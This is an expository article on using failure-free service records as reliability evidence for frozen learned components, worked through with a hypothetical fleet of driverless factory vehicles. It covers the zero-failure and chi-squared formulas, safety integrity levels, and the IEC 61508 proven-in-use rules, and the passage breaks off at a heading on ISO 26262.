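# Reliability evidence from service for learned components that are frozen in deployment

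## What evidence from service is, and why a frozen component might earn it

Evidence from service is the record of a component's behaviour in real use. Safety engineers use it to argue that the component will keep behaving acceptably. They do this for valves and sensors and, more contentiously, for software. Learned components are a newer candidate for this argument. Their behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data in training, as in a neural network that detects people. Engineers often freeze these components, keeping the parameters fixed while the component is in service.

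If a frozen component has run for a year without a dangerous failure, its supplier can claim, roughly, that it fails less often than some stated rate. The claim applies only to that exact component in the conditions it met during the year, and only if somebody would have noticed the failures.

### The factory vehicles

A hypothetical factory has 500 driverless vehicles. Each has a camera and a frozen image classifier, which must stop the vehicle when a person is in its path. Each vehicle runs 2,000 hours a year, and a person is in its path about once every 10 hours. The fleet therefore runs 1,000,000 hours a year and has about 100,000 such encounters.

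The operator's target is fewer than 1 missed stop in 10,000 encounters. A fleet exactly at that limit would miss about ten stops a year, so a year with none is encouraging. A single vehicle has only 200 encounters a year and would need 50 years to reach 10,000, so the operator has to pool the fleet's records. Pooling makes sense only if all 500 vehicles carry the same component.

### Basic terms

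| Term | Meaning | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | One occasion on which the component must act correctly for the system to stay safe | A person is in the vehicle's path |
| Dangerous failure | A wrong output that could lead to harm, whether or not harm followed | The classifier misses the person, even if the person steps aside in time |
| Exposure | The recorded number of demands, hours or miles over which somebody looked for failures | 100,000 demands, or 1,000,000 hours, a year |
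| Operational profile | The situations a component meets in service, with how often each occurs | This factory's mix of lighting, clothing, postures and clutter |
| Configuration | Everything that fixes the component's behaviour: parameters, pre-processing, thresholds, compiled code, processor and sensor | One trained network, one detection threshold, one model of camera and processor |
| Assurance case | A structured argument, with evidence attached, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | The argument an assessor reads before vehicles and people share an aisle |

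Counting demands requires deciding where each one begins and ends. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, note that IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industries, does not formally define "demand". They interpret it as a predefined state or event that requires a response. For a camera, this could be defined in several ways, because one encounter produces many images. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each invocation of a classifier as one demand, but acknowledge that successive invocations may depend on one another. The factory operator counts the whole encounter as one demand, so that forty images of the same person don't inflate the exposure.

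A classifier can also err by missing a person or by stopping the vehicle for a shadow. Only the miss counts as dangerous here. Needless stops still matter because they tempt the operator to make the classifier less sensitive, which changes its threshold and therefore its configuration.

Ladkin's *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (2013) uses an invented case to show that evidence from service depends heavily on configuration and operational profile. A supplier has 100 temperature sensors in the field, all running version 1.4 of its software, with more than half a million hours of operation and no dangerous failure. When a chip goes out of production, the supplier fits the manufacturer's replacement and sells the sensor to a plant where extreme heat and humidity occur for a few hours every day. In the earlier plants such conditions were rare, and the plant shut down afterwards, which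 restarted the software. In the new plant the replacement chips raise more error conditions, a log overflows, and the sensor fails dangerously about once every two weeks, although the requirement allows only one such failure in roughly ten years. The software is still version 1.4, but its failure-free hours came from sensors with different chips in milder conditions.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same discipline to AI, tying any reliability claim to a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope and documented evidence. It also warns that the usual capability metrics do not measure how likely a system is to perform correctly over repeated demands. A high score on a test set of photographs therefore cannot replace a count of missed stops.

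A complete claim needs two numbers. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes the failure probability, which describes how the service behaves, from the confidence, which concerns the uncertainty in the assessment. "Fewer than 1 missed stop in 10,000, with 95% confidence" contains both. The 95% may be a classical confidence level or a Bayesian probability, and the assessor needs to know which.

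### Why the target is not a safety integrity level

Readers who know functional safety may want to translate the factory's target into a safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, has four of these levels, and each limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The unit depends on how often the function has to act. According to HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, engineers rate a function per demand if it acts no more than once a year, and per hour if it acts more often. Lundteigen and colleagues give the bands:

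| Level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | Continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each factory vehicle meets about 200 demands a year, so IEC 61508 would rate its stopping function per hour. Multiplying 0.1 demands per hour by 10⁻⁴ failures per demand gives 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is the weakest edge of SIL 1. Someone who looks up "fewer than 1 in 10,000" in the per-demand column instead will wrongly arrive at SIL 4, the strictest band. Even SIL 1 is too generous a rating for the classifier, because a SIL applies to the whole safety function, and the brakes and controller need a share of the same failure allowance. A SIL also includes requirements for how engineers develop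 the system, which no count of demands can meet, so the factory's target is only a statistical one.

The unit is less settled elsewhere. IEC 61511 permits either a per-demand or a per-hour measure for functions that act more than once a year, and Lundteigen and colleagues found no guidance in it on how to choose. In their case study of a valve that relieves pressure in a gas flare system, an increase from 2 to 20 demands a year raised the per-demand requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3 but left the per-hour requirement unchanged. The draft third edition of the definitions in IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps separate entries for low, high and continuous demand and adds definitions for artificial intelligence.

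### Random and systematic faults

Random hardware faults, such as a corroded connector or a failed camera sensor, come from wear and chance. Systematic faults are design flaws that cause the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling industry glossary, distinguishes the two by probability, stating that a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 once its conditions are met.

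HSE recommends redundancy and fault detection against random failures, and a managed safety lifecycle and diverse technology against systematic ones. A second copy of the factory's classifier would help if the first processor failed, but not if the network misclassified a posture, since both copies would misclassify it.

Most misses by a frozen classifier are systematic, meaning that the network will normally miss the same person again if it is given exactly the same image on the same hardware. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that probability still has a place in assessing such a component, though some engineers conclude otherwise. "Systematic" describes only how a fault becomes a failure, and the timing remains uncertain because nobody knows when the next triggering input will arrive. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability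 and Dependability*, add that nobody knows which untried inputs would cause a failure. Anyone who did know could use the information to repair the fault.

Suppose the factory's classifier always misses a person who crouches behind a pallet in dim light. If this situation arises in 1 in 50,000 demands, the fault adds 1 in 50,000 to the probability of failure per demand. A change in the lighting or in how people work changes that probability, even though the network stays the same.

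The simplest statistical model treats demands as repeated trials, like coin tosses. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) sets out when software fits this model. Each trial needs a known starting state, a triggering input and a definite outcome. The probability of failure must be the same every time and must not depend on earlier trials. Software with a counter that increases from run to run until it overflows doesn't meet this requirement unless the memory is reset before each run.

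Daniels and Tudor, who criticised the approach, gave the example of a program that crashes on 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and crashed the next day. Ladkin replied that the date is one of the program's inputs, and that this kind of statistics gives no confidence about an input the program has never received. The reply is sound, but the practitioner still has the harder job of knowing which inputs matter. In the factory, these might include a new colour of work jacket.

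Repeated images need similar care because a classifier's errors on them may not be independent. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) models a learned sign detector as if each wrong response to an image were a random failure with a constant probability, and combines the responses to several images by voting. Its worst case is a detector that fails consistently across the whole sequence. For example, the factory's classifier might miss a person in 1 image out of 10, and the vehicle might stop if the classifier detects the person in any of four images. If the misses are independent, the vehicle fails to stop for 1 person in 10,000. If they all come from the person's posture, which stays the same through all four images, it fails to stop for 1 in 10.

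Jensen (2015) raises a more general objection in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a mailing-list reply to Littlewood. Jensen argues that software failures in combat are too irregular and interdependent for ordinary probability models. In his own message, Littlewood accepts that the simple models do not suit every system. A factory with fixed routes and regular shifts suits them far better than a battlefield does, though the operator still has to show that its conditions are steady.

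Service evidence, such as a year without failures, can support a claim about a component's overall failure rate, but it is poor evidence that the component has no faults. Littlewood reproduces data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in about 5,000 years of running. The factory fleet runs for the equivalent of about 114 years in one calendar year, so a fault that rare would have roughly a 2% chance of appearing in that time. One such fault hardly affects the failure rate, although many together could.

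This reasoning applies wherever a fault came from. A programmer's slip and a gap in the training data both lie dormant until the wrong input arrives, and an operator can count the resulting failures in the same way. That is the main reason to think a frozen learned component might earn trust as other software does, and it may need service evidence more. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically, do not scale to large neural networks, so verification has to rely on testing. But the same work finds significant error rates in learned components and says that training tends to favour common cases over rare ones. A year of service also supplies the fewest demands for rare cases.

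### Three arrangements for change

Some learned components keep learning in service. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that such an algorithm may come to give a different output for the same inputs than it gave at clearance. Simply counting demands is then weaker evidence of reliability. If the factory's classifier adjusted its parameters every night, a slightly different component would handle each day's 270 or so demands.

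Other components are frozen but replaced from time to time. The supplier trains a new version, tests it and sends it to the fleet, and the parameters stay fixed until the next release. The factory's classifier works this way. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that all AI-based medical devices on the American market were also frozen, or "locked" in the FDA's term, when the agency issued its final guidance on planned changes.

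Replacing some components requires recalling the unit, for example because the parameters sit in read-only memory and the product has no update channel. These components can build up the longest unbroken service records, but they also keep every fault until the recall.

### The dilemma

Evidence accumulates only while the component stays the same, yet a component that stays the same keeps its known faults.

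Suppose that nine months into the year, after 75,000 demands without a missed stop, a test engineer discovers that the factory's classifier fails to detect people carrying large reflective panels. The operator could keep the present version and narrow its operating domain (the conditions in which it may be used) by banning such panels from the vehicle aisles. That version would keep adding to its service record, but the fault would remain, and safety would depend on people obeying the ban. Or the supplier could retrain the network, which may fix the fault, but the vehicles would then carry a component that has never handled a demand in service.

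Littlewood explains that a repaired program does not simply inherit its old record, because a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free operation since the last fix. Ladkin's sensor supplier has to do much the same after its repair, and cannot count the hours of version 1.4, by then "disproven in use", towards version 1.5. Retraining adds to the concern, since it can alter parameters throughout a network where a programmer might have changed a few lines.

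Never changing the component does not solve the problem either. The National Academies point out that many of these systems work in an open world, where they will meet things their training data did not contain. Their developers need a continuing process to detect these things, collect data on them and retrain the component. Each retraining puts the accumulated evidence in doubt.

According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), people often either reuse the old evidence in full or discard it all. Full reuse is the mistake that allowed Ladkin's sensor into the hotter plant. If the factory discarded everything, it would lose the evidence from 75,000 demands, possibly because of a change that made the classifier better.

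## How much failure-free service a claim needs

The factory's operator needs to know how strong the evidence from those 75,000 demands was before deciding how much of it to keep. The basic calculation takes a few lines of algebra, and specialists mostly argue about when its result is meaningful.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the classifier misses a person with the same probability p on every demand, independently of earlier demands. It then handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a failure probability below p with classical confidence C, the operator needs a run so long that a component failing with probability p would complete it cleanly at most 1 − C of the time:

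(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the length of the run:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3.0 and −ln 0.01 is about 4.6, the claim needs about 3/p failure-free demands for 95% confidence and about 4.6/p for 99%.

The factory's target is 1 missed stop in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 30,000 failure-free demands, and the fleet gets that many demands in under four months. Showing it with 99% confidence takes 46,000, or about five and a half months. The 75,000 clean demands in the earlier example would have supported a stronger claim than the target, about 1 in 25,000 with 95% classical confidence.

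The 95% describes the procedure. If the true failure probability is 1 in 10,000 or worse, no more than 5% of such runs will end without a failure. It is not the probability that this particular classifier meets its target, although *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains it in roughly those terms, as a better than 19-in-20 chance. That reading requires a Bayesian starting belief about the failure probability. An assessor who starts by treating every value as equally likely gets a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ that the true value is at most p, which is almost the same number, but other starting beliefs give other answers.

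Industries differ on how much confidence is enough. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, note that 95% and 99% are common but that carmakers sometimes use 50% for vehicle components. According to *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a guide from the chipmaker Analog Devices, the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 uses 70%. The factory's target would take about 12,000 clean demands at 70% confidence and about 6,900 at 50%. A supplier's failure rate is therefore incomplete without its confidence level, because the required record is more than six times as long at 99% as at 50%.

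A good component can also fail the trial by bad luck. A classifier that misses 1 person in 20,000 is twice as good as the factory requires, but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 demands without a miss. One that misses 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance. The supplier needs either a component far better than the target or a plan for what to do after a failure.

### When failures occur

The general formula allows for f observed failures:

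n ≥ χ²(C; 2f + 2) / 2p

Here χ²(C; 2f + 2) is the value that a chi-squared variable with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom falls below with probability C. Spreadsheets and statistical tables give it. With no failures and 95% confidence it is 5.991, half of which is the 3.0 in the zero-failure rule. With one failure it is 9.488, which raises the factory's requirement to 47,400 demands.

| Missed stops seen | Demands needed, 95% classical confidence | Fleet time | Demands needed, 99% classical confidence | Fleet time |
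|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3.6 months | 46,000 | 5.5 months |
| 1 | 47,400 | 5.7 months | 66,400 | 8.0 months |
| 2 | 63,000 | 7.6 months | 84,100 | 10.1 months |
| 3 | 77,500 | 9.3 months | 100,500 | 12.1 months |

The operator should choose a row before the trial begins. Suppose the operator plans to stop at 30,000 demands if there are no misses, but to continue to 47,400 if there is one. A classifier exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, so the actual confidence level is closer to 92% than 95%.

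The formula also assumes that the component stays in service unchanged after it fails. Analog Devices notes that some engineers find this unacceptable for systematic faults, and would fix the cause and restart the count from zero. An operator whose detector has just missed a person would probably agree. The lower rows of the table are useful mainly when the operator understands the fault and has another safeguard against it.

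### From demands to hours

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how to convert a failure probability per demand into a rate per hour. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, its probability of failing within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). For small p this is very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt), the formula for a component with a constant failure rate of Kp per hour. The same rule therefore applies to hours, and a claim at 95% classical confidence needs failure-free hours equal to 3 divided by the target hourly rate.

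The factory's target, 10⁻⁵ per hour in this unit, requires 300,000 failure-free hours, which the fleet again completes in under four months. A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour would require 30 million hours, or 30 years of fleet operation, which is longer than the vehicles would last.

### The figures in IEC 61508

Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which is guidance and not a requirement, presents the same arithmetic in a table for software that already has an operating history. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table, and the figures below follow that copy except for one entry.

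| Level | Failure-free demands, 95% | Failure-free demands, 99% | Failure-free hours, 95% | Failure-free hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 2 | 3 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10² | 4.6 × 10² | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |

The exception is the last one, which Daniels and Tudor's copy gives as 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. That must be a misprint, because 99% confidence would then need fewer failure-free hours than 95%.

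Ladkin and Littlewood publish a similar table with figures ten times smaller. For a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 1, they give 3 × 10⁵ hours at 95% confidence, while the annex gives 3 × 10⁶. Both tables apply the rule correctly, but Ladkin and Littlewood divide by the highest failure rate in each SIL band and the annex divides by the lowest. Analog Devices suggests that the annex allows the software only about a tenth of the permitted failure rate to leave room for the other parts of the safety function.

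The difference matters in the factory, whose target is at the upper edge of SIL 1. The fleet would reach Ladkin and Littlewood's figure in under four months but would need three years to reach the annex's. An assessor who receives "the SIL 1 figure" should ask which edge of the band it is based on.

Analog Devices derives the demand columns from the hours by assuming one demand a year and about 10,000 hours in a year, so 30 million hours at SIL 2 become 3,000 demands. The direct rule also gives 3,000 demands for a failure probability of 10⁻³. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, point out that the annex wrongly pairs each figure with a whole band. Failure-free service cannot show that a component fails more often than the band's lower edge, and users only need to know that it fails less often than the upper edge.

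### Claims that service cannot reach

The operating time needed to support a reliability claim grows in proportion to the mean time to failure claimed, and for the strictest claims it becomes impractically long. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for one failure would be 1.14 million years with a single unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel.

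They also examined whether testers could save time by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from an earlier experiment on six programs, they fitted a trend to the falling failure rate and extended it to the rate a flight system needs. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. These estimates also assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

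Their calculations leave an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly, because testers can compress years of demands into a short time. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years. Service evidence cannot be compressed this way because it depends on real demands, which an operator can accumulate faster only by running more units.

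Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider how far a failure-free record predicts future reliability. If an assessor starts with no preference among possible failure rates, the Bayesian probability that a component will survive a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A component that has run for a year without failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another year without failure. For a 95% chance, it would need a record of 19 failure-free years.

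This is only a limited problem for the factory, because its target allows almost ten missed stops a year. But it means that a failure-free record alone cannot support a claim that an aircraft function will never fail in the life of a fleet. An assessor who has good grounds for optimism before service begins can predict further, but those grounds must come from something other than the failure-free record.

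Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% classical confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its developer would need 275 million failure-free miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times more frequent than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to support a claim about them.

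Ten years later, Waymo has driven roughly RAND's headline distance of 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The evidence is now strong for injuries but not for deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, a French news report from September 2026, notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Waymo's total also spans successive software releases, each assessed before approval, whereas RAND's figure is for a single unchanged system with no fatalities.

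Engineers can reduce the failure-free service a component needs by dividing the work between two channels. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system in which a complex channel does the normal job and a very simple one puts the system into a safe state if the complex one fails. The assessor estimates how often the complex channel fails and, separately, how likely the simple channel is to contain any fault. If both figures are 10⁻³, and causes that defeat both channels have a probability of 10⁻⁵, the system's failure probability is at most about 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The complex channel then needs a failure-free record of a few thousand demands, whereas a single component would need about 270,000 for the same claim with 95% classical confidence. Further testing of either channel would hardly reduce the system's failure probability, because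 most of it comes from the shared causes.

### The conditions behind the arithmetic

These figures depend on four conditions: the item does not change, its operational profile stays the same, somebody detects every failure, and demands are independent enough to count separately. If any condition fails, the claim is weaker, sometimes by an amount the operator can calculate. The table below starts from 30,000 demands with no recorded miss, which would support a claimed miss rate of 1 in 10,000 if all four conditions held.

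| Condition | A possible breach in the factory | Best claim at 95% classical confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged item | The supplier installed a new version after 20,000 demands | 1 in 3,300 for the new version, from its own 10,000 demands |
| Same operational profile | In future, 1 demand in 10,000 will be of a kind absent from the record | 1 in 5,000, if the classifier misses all of the new kind |
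| Perfect failure detection | Staff notice only half of the missed stops | 1 in 5,000 |
| Independent demands | Vehicles travel in convoys of five, which all detect a given person or all miss them | 1 in 2,000, from 6,000 separate encounters |

In practice the operator seldom knows the size of the breach. Ladkin and Littlewood give an example in which an engineer cannot tell that there is one. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode in which the normal safety function does not work. The supplier's operating history omits that combination because it is irrelevant to ordinary use. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the two operational profiles otherwise match.

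Hidden dependencies cause similar trouble. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not use satellite positioning, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Ladkin recounts a trial at sea in which jamming disabled a ship's radar because one small bought-in part relied on the GPS signal for timing. The radar's manufacturer had also believed that it did not use GPS.

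From such cases Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the past and future distributions of inputs must be identical, not merely similar. They apply this strictly to a real-time operating system with 10⁸ failure-free hours. They treat everything the system receives between start-up and shutdown as one input, and argue that the same sparse set of inputs would have to occur again in future. On that reading no camera-based component could qualify, because a camera almost never records the same image twice. But the rule requires only that past and future demands come from the same distribution. The factory's operator has to show that the mix of people, lighting and clutter will be the same, but not that the same people will walk down the same aisles.

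*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* also rejects relaxing the conditions slightly in return for slightly less confidence, because software can behave very differently on two nearly identical inputs. The paper is right about behaviour but too pessimistic about the failure rate. If nothing carries over from one demand to the next, a new kind of situation that makes up 1 demand in 10,000 can add at most 1 in 10,000 to the failure probability. An increase that large would still use up the factory's entire allowance.

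A component that remembers earlier inputs can sometimes still meet the conditions, as Ladkin and Littlewood show. Their example is a function that must store recent readings to detect a rapid rise in temperature. Its failures fit the simple model if an engineer treats the whole sequence of readings as one input and the function retains nothing else. The factory's vehicle might likewise combine several images before deciding to stop. An engineer can then count the whole encounter as one demand, provided the vehicle clears its stored images before the next one.

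### The dispute over software

Daniels and Tudor argue that software breaks these conditions so often that engineers should not use the simple model for it, except in special cases such as an interlock with no memory. Littlewood and Strigini replied in a letter, and Ladkin in a longer article. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the original paper mixes up misuse of the model, doubts about its validity, and shortage of evidence. Separating these objections settles much of the disagreement.

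The program that crashes on 29 February is a case of misuse. Ladkin's point about inputs the program has never received applies here. Littlewood and Strigini also call the error a textbook sampling mistake, because if the program's behaviour depends on the date, the sample has to cover the dates on which it will run.

Daniels and Tudor give a more serious example, a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter on each run. It works correctly 65,535 times and fails the next time, when the counter returns to zero. Just before that certain failure, the zero-failure rule would have supported a claim of fewer than 1 failure in about 22,000 runs, with 95% classical confidence. Ladkin's rule about resetting memory excludes such runs, and Littlewood and Strigini add that guidance on software with memory has existed since at least 1997. Both replies are correct, but they require somebody to know that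 the counter exists, and a customer who has only the supplier's operating record cannot know that. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves say that an assessor usually needs to know how the software works inside.

Daniels and Tudor's view of pooling is more accurate in practice than Ladkin's. They say that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives no confidence that one copy will run for two hours. Ladkin sees no relevant difference between a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies, but that is true only if nothing builds up from one trial to the next. In his own temperature-sensor example, a log built up and then overflowed. If the factory restarts its vehicles at the end of every eight-hour shift, it collects no evidence about the ninth hour of running, however many vehicles it owns.

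Their point that faults cluster in a few parts of a program does little to weaken the method. It may help engineers decide where to look for more faults, but the failure rate of an unchanged program depends on how often inputs trigger its faults, not on where they are in the code. Ladkin observes that if the triggers for hidden modes turn up by chance in normal use, the resulting failures belong in the count like any others. But the past frequency of a trigger doesn't indicate when an attacker will choose to use it. The objection does weaken the method in that case, so a factory worried about sabotage needs other evidence.

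The chi-squared formula allows for failures in the record, so Daniels and Tudor's further claim that the mathematics requires a record with none is wrong. But they are right that 10,000 hours without a failure are stronger evidence of reliability than 10,000 hours in which engineers found and fixed ten faults, even though neither program has a known fault at the end.

Nobody in the dispute believes that testing or service can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour before a system enters use. They disagree about what follows for more modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini point to the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, which was allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 demands because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. Engineers demonstrated by statistical testing that it met this target. The simple model suited the reactor because demands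 were rare, perhaps a year apart, and so unlikely to affect one another. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a middle position, arguing that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. The factory's target is ten times stricter than Sizewell B's but can still be demonstrated, because a fleet of 500 vehicles meets so many demands.

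Daniels and Tudor recommend disciplined development and formal methods instead of statistics. Their main evidence is the record of DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, the standards for airborne software. They report that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to these standards failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini respond that this is itself a statistical argument from service, without the calculation. Ladkin adds the example of a colleague whose company makes industrial sensors. The sensors' software has run for decades without a software-related failure, but it predates IEC 61508. Rewriting it to satisfy the standard would sacrifice that record, because the new program would have no service history.

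The alternative is also harder to apply to a learned component, because formal methods do not yet scale to large neural networks. Daniels and Tudor's own account of aviation gives a reason to count failures in service. They attribute several accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to software that correctly implemented unsafe requirements. Checking a program against its requirements cannot reveal that kind of error, but the factory's count can, because it includes every person the vehicle should have stopped for and did not, regardless of the specification.

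## What safety standards accept as evidence from service

Three widely used safety standards let engineers offer a component's past operation as evidence: IEC 61508 in industry, ISO 26262 in road vehicles and DO-178C in airborne software. Their main requirements are much the same as those of the arithmetic, namely an unchanged component, matching operating conditions and a record of every failure. They differ on how much operation is enough, and DO-178C does not assign failure rates to software. Their committees wrote them for conventional programs, so whether a learned component can qualify depends largely on how an assessor interprets the requirements.

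### IEC 61508: proven in use

IEC 61508 offers three routes for software that already exists. Route 1S covers software that the supplier originally developed to the standard. Route 2S requires the supplier to show that the software is proven in use. Route 3S relies on analysis and testing instead of an operating history.

The conditions for Route 2S are in clause 7.4.10 of Part 2. An IEC FAQ answer on "proven in use", reposted by the automation company Omron, summarises them as they stood in the first edition. Suppose the supplier of the factory's classifier wants to sell the same frozen version to a warehouse, citing a year without failures in the factory as evidence.

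| Condition | What the supplier would have to show the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Earlier conditions of use were the same or sufficiently close | Lighting, clothing, vehicle speeds and camera height match |
| Analysis and testing cover every difference | The classifier still detects people in the warehouse's high-visibility vests |
| The claimed failure rate has a sufficient statistical basis | At least 30,000 demands without a miss, for the factory's target at 95% classical confidence |
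| Failure data collection was adequate | The factory had a way to find misses that hurt nobody |
| The claim covers only functions and interfaces that qualify | The classifier stops the vehicle for people, and nobody relies on it to stop for pallets |

The assessor must also weigh the component's complexity, the novelty of its design, the consequences of a failure and how much of the risk reduction the component provides. A neural network's complexity and novelty both count against it.

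Even a perfect service record cannot replace the limits on hardware architecture, the calculation of random hardware failures or the requirements on what the system does when it detects a fault. The warehouse's engineers would still have to work out how often the camera and processor break down.

Much of the work is record-keeping. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes the requirements as very demanding and leaves overall responsibility with the end user, even if a supplier does the assessment. The user needs, among other things, a formal system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, recorded hours for each device, evidence of the manufacturer's quality management and a history of firmware revisions. For the classifier, the user must therefore log needless stops separately from misses and treat each new set of parameters as a revision.

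Clause 7.4.10.3 requires an impact analysis of the differences between the old and new settings. Analog Devices notes that the clause does not specify which differences matter, and suggests temperature range, clock speed, power supply and the spread of input values. For a camera, the spread of input values is the hardest to check, because engineers can measure a voltage more easily than they can list the ways two buildings look different.

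Part 3 of the standard covers software but refers readers to clause 7.4.10 in Part 2, which excludes software. Ladkin objected that the 2010 edition also requires only "sufficiently similar" use, a test that the temperature sensor in his example could have passed even though the new plant was hotter. In 2013 a German committee drafted stricter conditions. Ladkin explained that they were meant to ensure that the relevant statistical properties of future use are identical to those of the recorded past use, in a message reproduced in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013).

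IEC's 2016 technical specification on the subject, TS 61508-3-1, covers only SIL 1 and SIL 2. IEC requires a description of the software that records its previous use and meets the standard's rules for a requirements specification. According to a summary by IEC's distributor, the hardware, compiler settings, configuration and interfaces should closely match those of the earlier use, and the supplier has to analyse any deviation.

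Two of these points cause trouble for the classifier. Its supplier can state that the vehicle must stop for people, but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels count as a person, which is why the supplier trained a network. The specification also warns that proof could be difficult where the input is analogue data. A camera image raises the same difficulty because it is a digitised measurement of light.

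### What the third edition changes

Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC had not published it by early December. *Understanding IEC 61508*, a 2025 blog post by the consultancy Gofore, predicted that the main parts would become official in 2027.

According to IEC's list of changes, the new Part 3 incorporates the 2016 specification and extends it to systematic capability 3 and 4. Systematic capability rates confidence that an element is free of systematic faults, on a four-level scale that corresponds to the four SILs. The proven-in-use rules for software will therefore no longer be limited to SIL 2 and below.

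The extension will help few suppliers, because demonstrating a SIL 3 failure rate takes at least 30 million failure-free hours at 95% classical confidence. A sensor maker with 100,000 identical units running day and night would accumulate those hours in under two weeks, but no unit would have run for longer than that.

IEC has also revised Annex D of Part 7, the source of the table of failure-free hours, with new wording, explanations and examples. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, complains that the old annex contains much less than a basic statistics course, and that it recommends the method particularly for operating systems, where he considers it close to infeasible. The list of main changes to Part 2, which contains clause 7.4.10, does not mention proven in use.

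### ISO 26262: hours by integrity level

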